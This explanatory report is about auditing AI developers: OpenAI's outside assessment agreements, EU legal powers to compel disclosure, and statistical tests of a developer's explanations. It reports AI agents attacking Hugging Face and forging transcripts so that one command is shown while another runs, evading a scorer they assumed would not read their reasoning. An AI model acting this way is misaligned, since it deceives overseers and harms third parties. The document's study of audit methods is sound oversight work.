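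The rules on publication affect how much readers can check. As thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a reward changed in March, Apollo can look for the change in the training records. If it finds nothing and OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal but not the engineer's statement, so readers will know that something is missing but not what it is.

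Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such messages are among the few records that could show what a developer intended. OpenAI had recently fired another critic, Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation.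 He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. It also quotes METR, which said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Thezvi welcomes the assessments but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

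OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated." The access goes well beyond an API, and Apollo's team will probably learn things about training that no outsider could have inferred. But OpenAI decides how far the assessors can investigate, and an explanation may depend on a record that they didn't know to request when they agreed the terms.

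### What the law can compel

A developer can refuse to give information to a voluntary assessor, but some regulators can require it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Article 91 allows the Commission to request the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply. The documentation must cover the training process, what the model is designed to optimise for, and where the training data came from.

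Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

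The Commission could use these powers to obtain most of the disclosures in the table, though neither article mentions making a developer retrain a model. It can use them only to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. An academic or a teacher faced with an unexplained refusal can't use them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people harmed by an AI product another way to seek evidence from the company. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

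If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

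The causal link in these cases is between the defect and the damage. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine and someone falls ill after taking it. The claimant needs the court to accept that the advice was defective and caused the illness, but doesn't have to identify the training data behind the advice. A presumption also determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so a claimant can win even if the suspected cause in training is only plausible.

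Lawsuits in the United States can also uncover records, because each side in a civil suit can demand relevant documents from the other. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

### Testing a disclosure

A developer already knows the facts its explanation has to fit, so a good fit is weak support. A better test is to derive an untested prediction from the explanation and check it. Suppose the developer tells the teacher that the refusals come from 300 fine-tuning examples about programs that copy themselves. The chatbot should then also refuse questions about quines, harmless programs that print their own code, but answer questions about keyloggers, which record what someone types and don't copy themselves. If this result has a probability of 0.7 under the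 developer's explanation and 0.1 under a general caution about malware, finding it multiplies the odds of the developer's explanation over general caution by 7, and not finding it divides them by 3.

The evidence is weaker if the developer already knew the result. A developer can read millions of its users' conversations, so it could write a false explanation that also fits the quines. The auditor should therefore choose the questions after receiving the explanation and keep them private until the test.

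For a system cause, the auditor can try to rebuild the public service from the bare model, the disclosed system prompt and the disclosed filter. If the developer has disclosed the whole system prompt, the rebuilt service should give the same distribution of replies as the public one, which can be checked with model equality testing. A mismatch shows that something differs, perhaps a second instruction or a different version of the model. If the two match, a large omission is less likely, at least for the topics sampled.

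Logs are more convincing when they agree with records that the developer doesn't control. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face occurred on July 13. Hugging Face separately reported that it had cut off the agents' access that day, and the transcripts showed the same thing. If a developer also publishes a hash of each prompt, log or dataset on the day it comes into use, others can detect later changes, because a changed file would produce a different hash. A matching hash doesn't prove that the service used the file, however.

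An auditor also has to check how the developer selected the records and whether any are missing. At first, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nearly every agent in such a sample will look like an attacker. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board.

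To see how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that had sent each one. They estimate that the transcripts include a bit over 90% of the board's activity. If they found 92 of the 100, the 95% interval would be about 85% to 96%. They also reconstructed the time of each action and checked their method against the exact times of 20 actions that OpenAI had retrieved.

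The agents, as well as the developer, may have a reason to alter the records. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. The false entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out that they missed better forgeries.

Repeating the developer's experiment is the strongest check on a training cause. The auditor could ask for eight models trained from the same checkpoint, four with the 300 examples and four without, under random labels. The auditor measures how often each model refuses worm questions, then names the four trained without the examples before seeing the key. An auditor who guessed would have a 1 in 70 (1.4%) chance of naming all four correctly. Some of the models should have 300 unrelated examples removed instead, in case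 removing any data has the same effect.

Hiding the labels keeps the auditor's expectations from biasing their judgement, but a dishonest developer could still secretly train four of the models to answer worm questions. To guard against that, the auditor has to inspect the code and data for all eight runs or, better, start the runs personally.

### When full access is not enough

Even with OpenAI's records and staff to consult, Wijk and colleagues couldn't explain everything. They don't know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12. They also don't know why agents that worked hard to disguise their actions seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. The agents may have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, or they may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

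Some evidence is never recorded, or is lost before anyone asks for it. In one case, the transcripts had no times for individual actions, and resetting the agents' virtual machines removed recent activity from the record. A developer that deletes old checkpoints may have to repeat months of training to find out when a behaviour began.

Other causes have no single source. A refusal may depend on thousands of examples that each contribute a little, so removing any hundred has no measurable effect. Chance can also have a large effect. Suppose a developer retrains a model six times on identical data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and the copies refuse between 10% and 70% of worm questions. The data would explain why the copies refuse at all, but no item in it could explain why the released model refuses 62% of the time rather than 20%.
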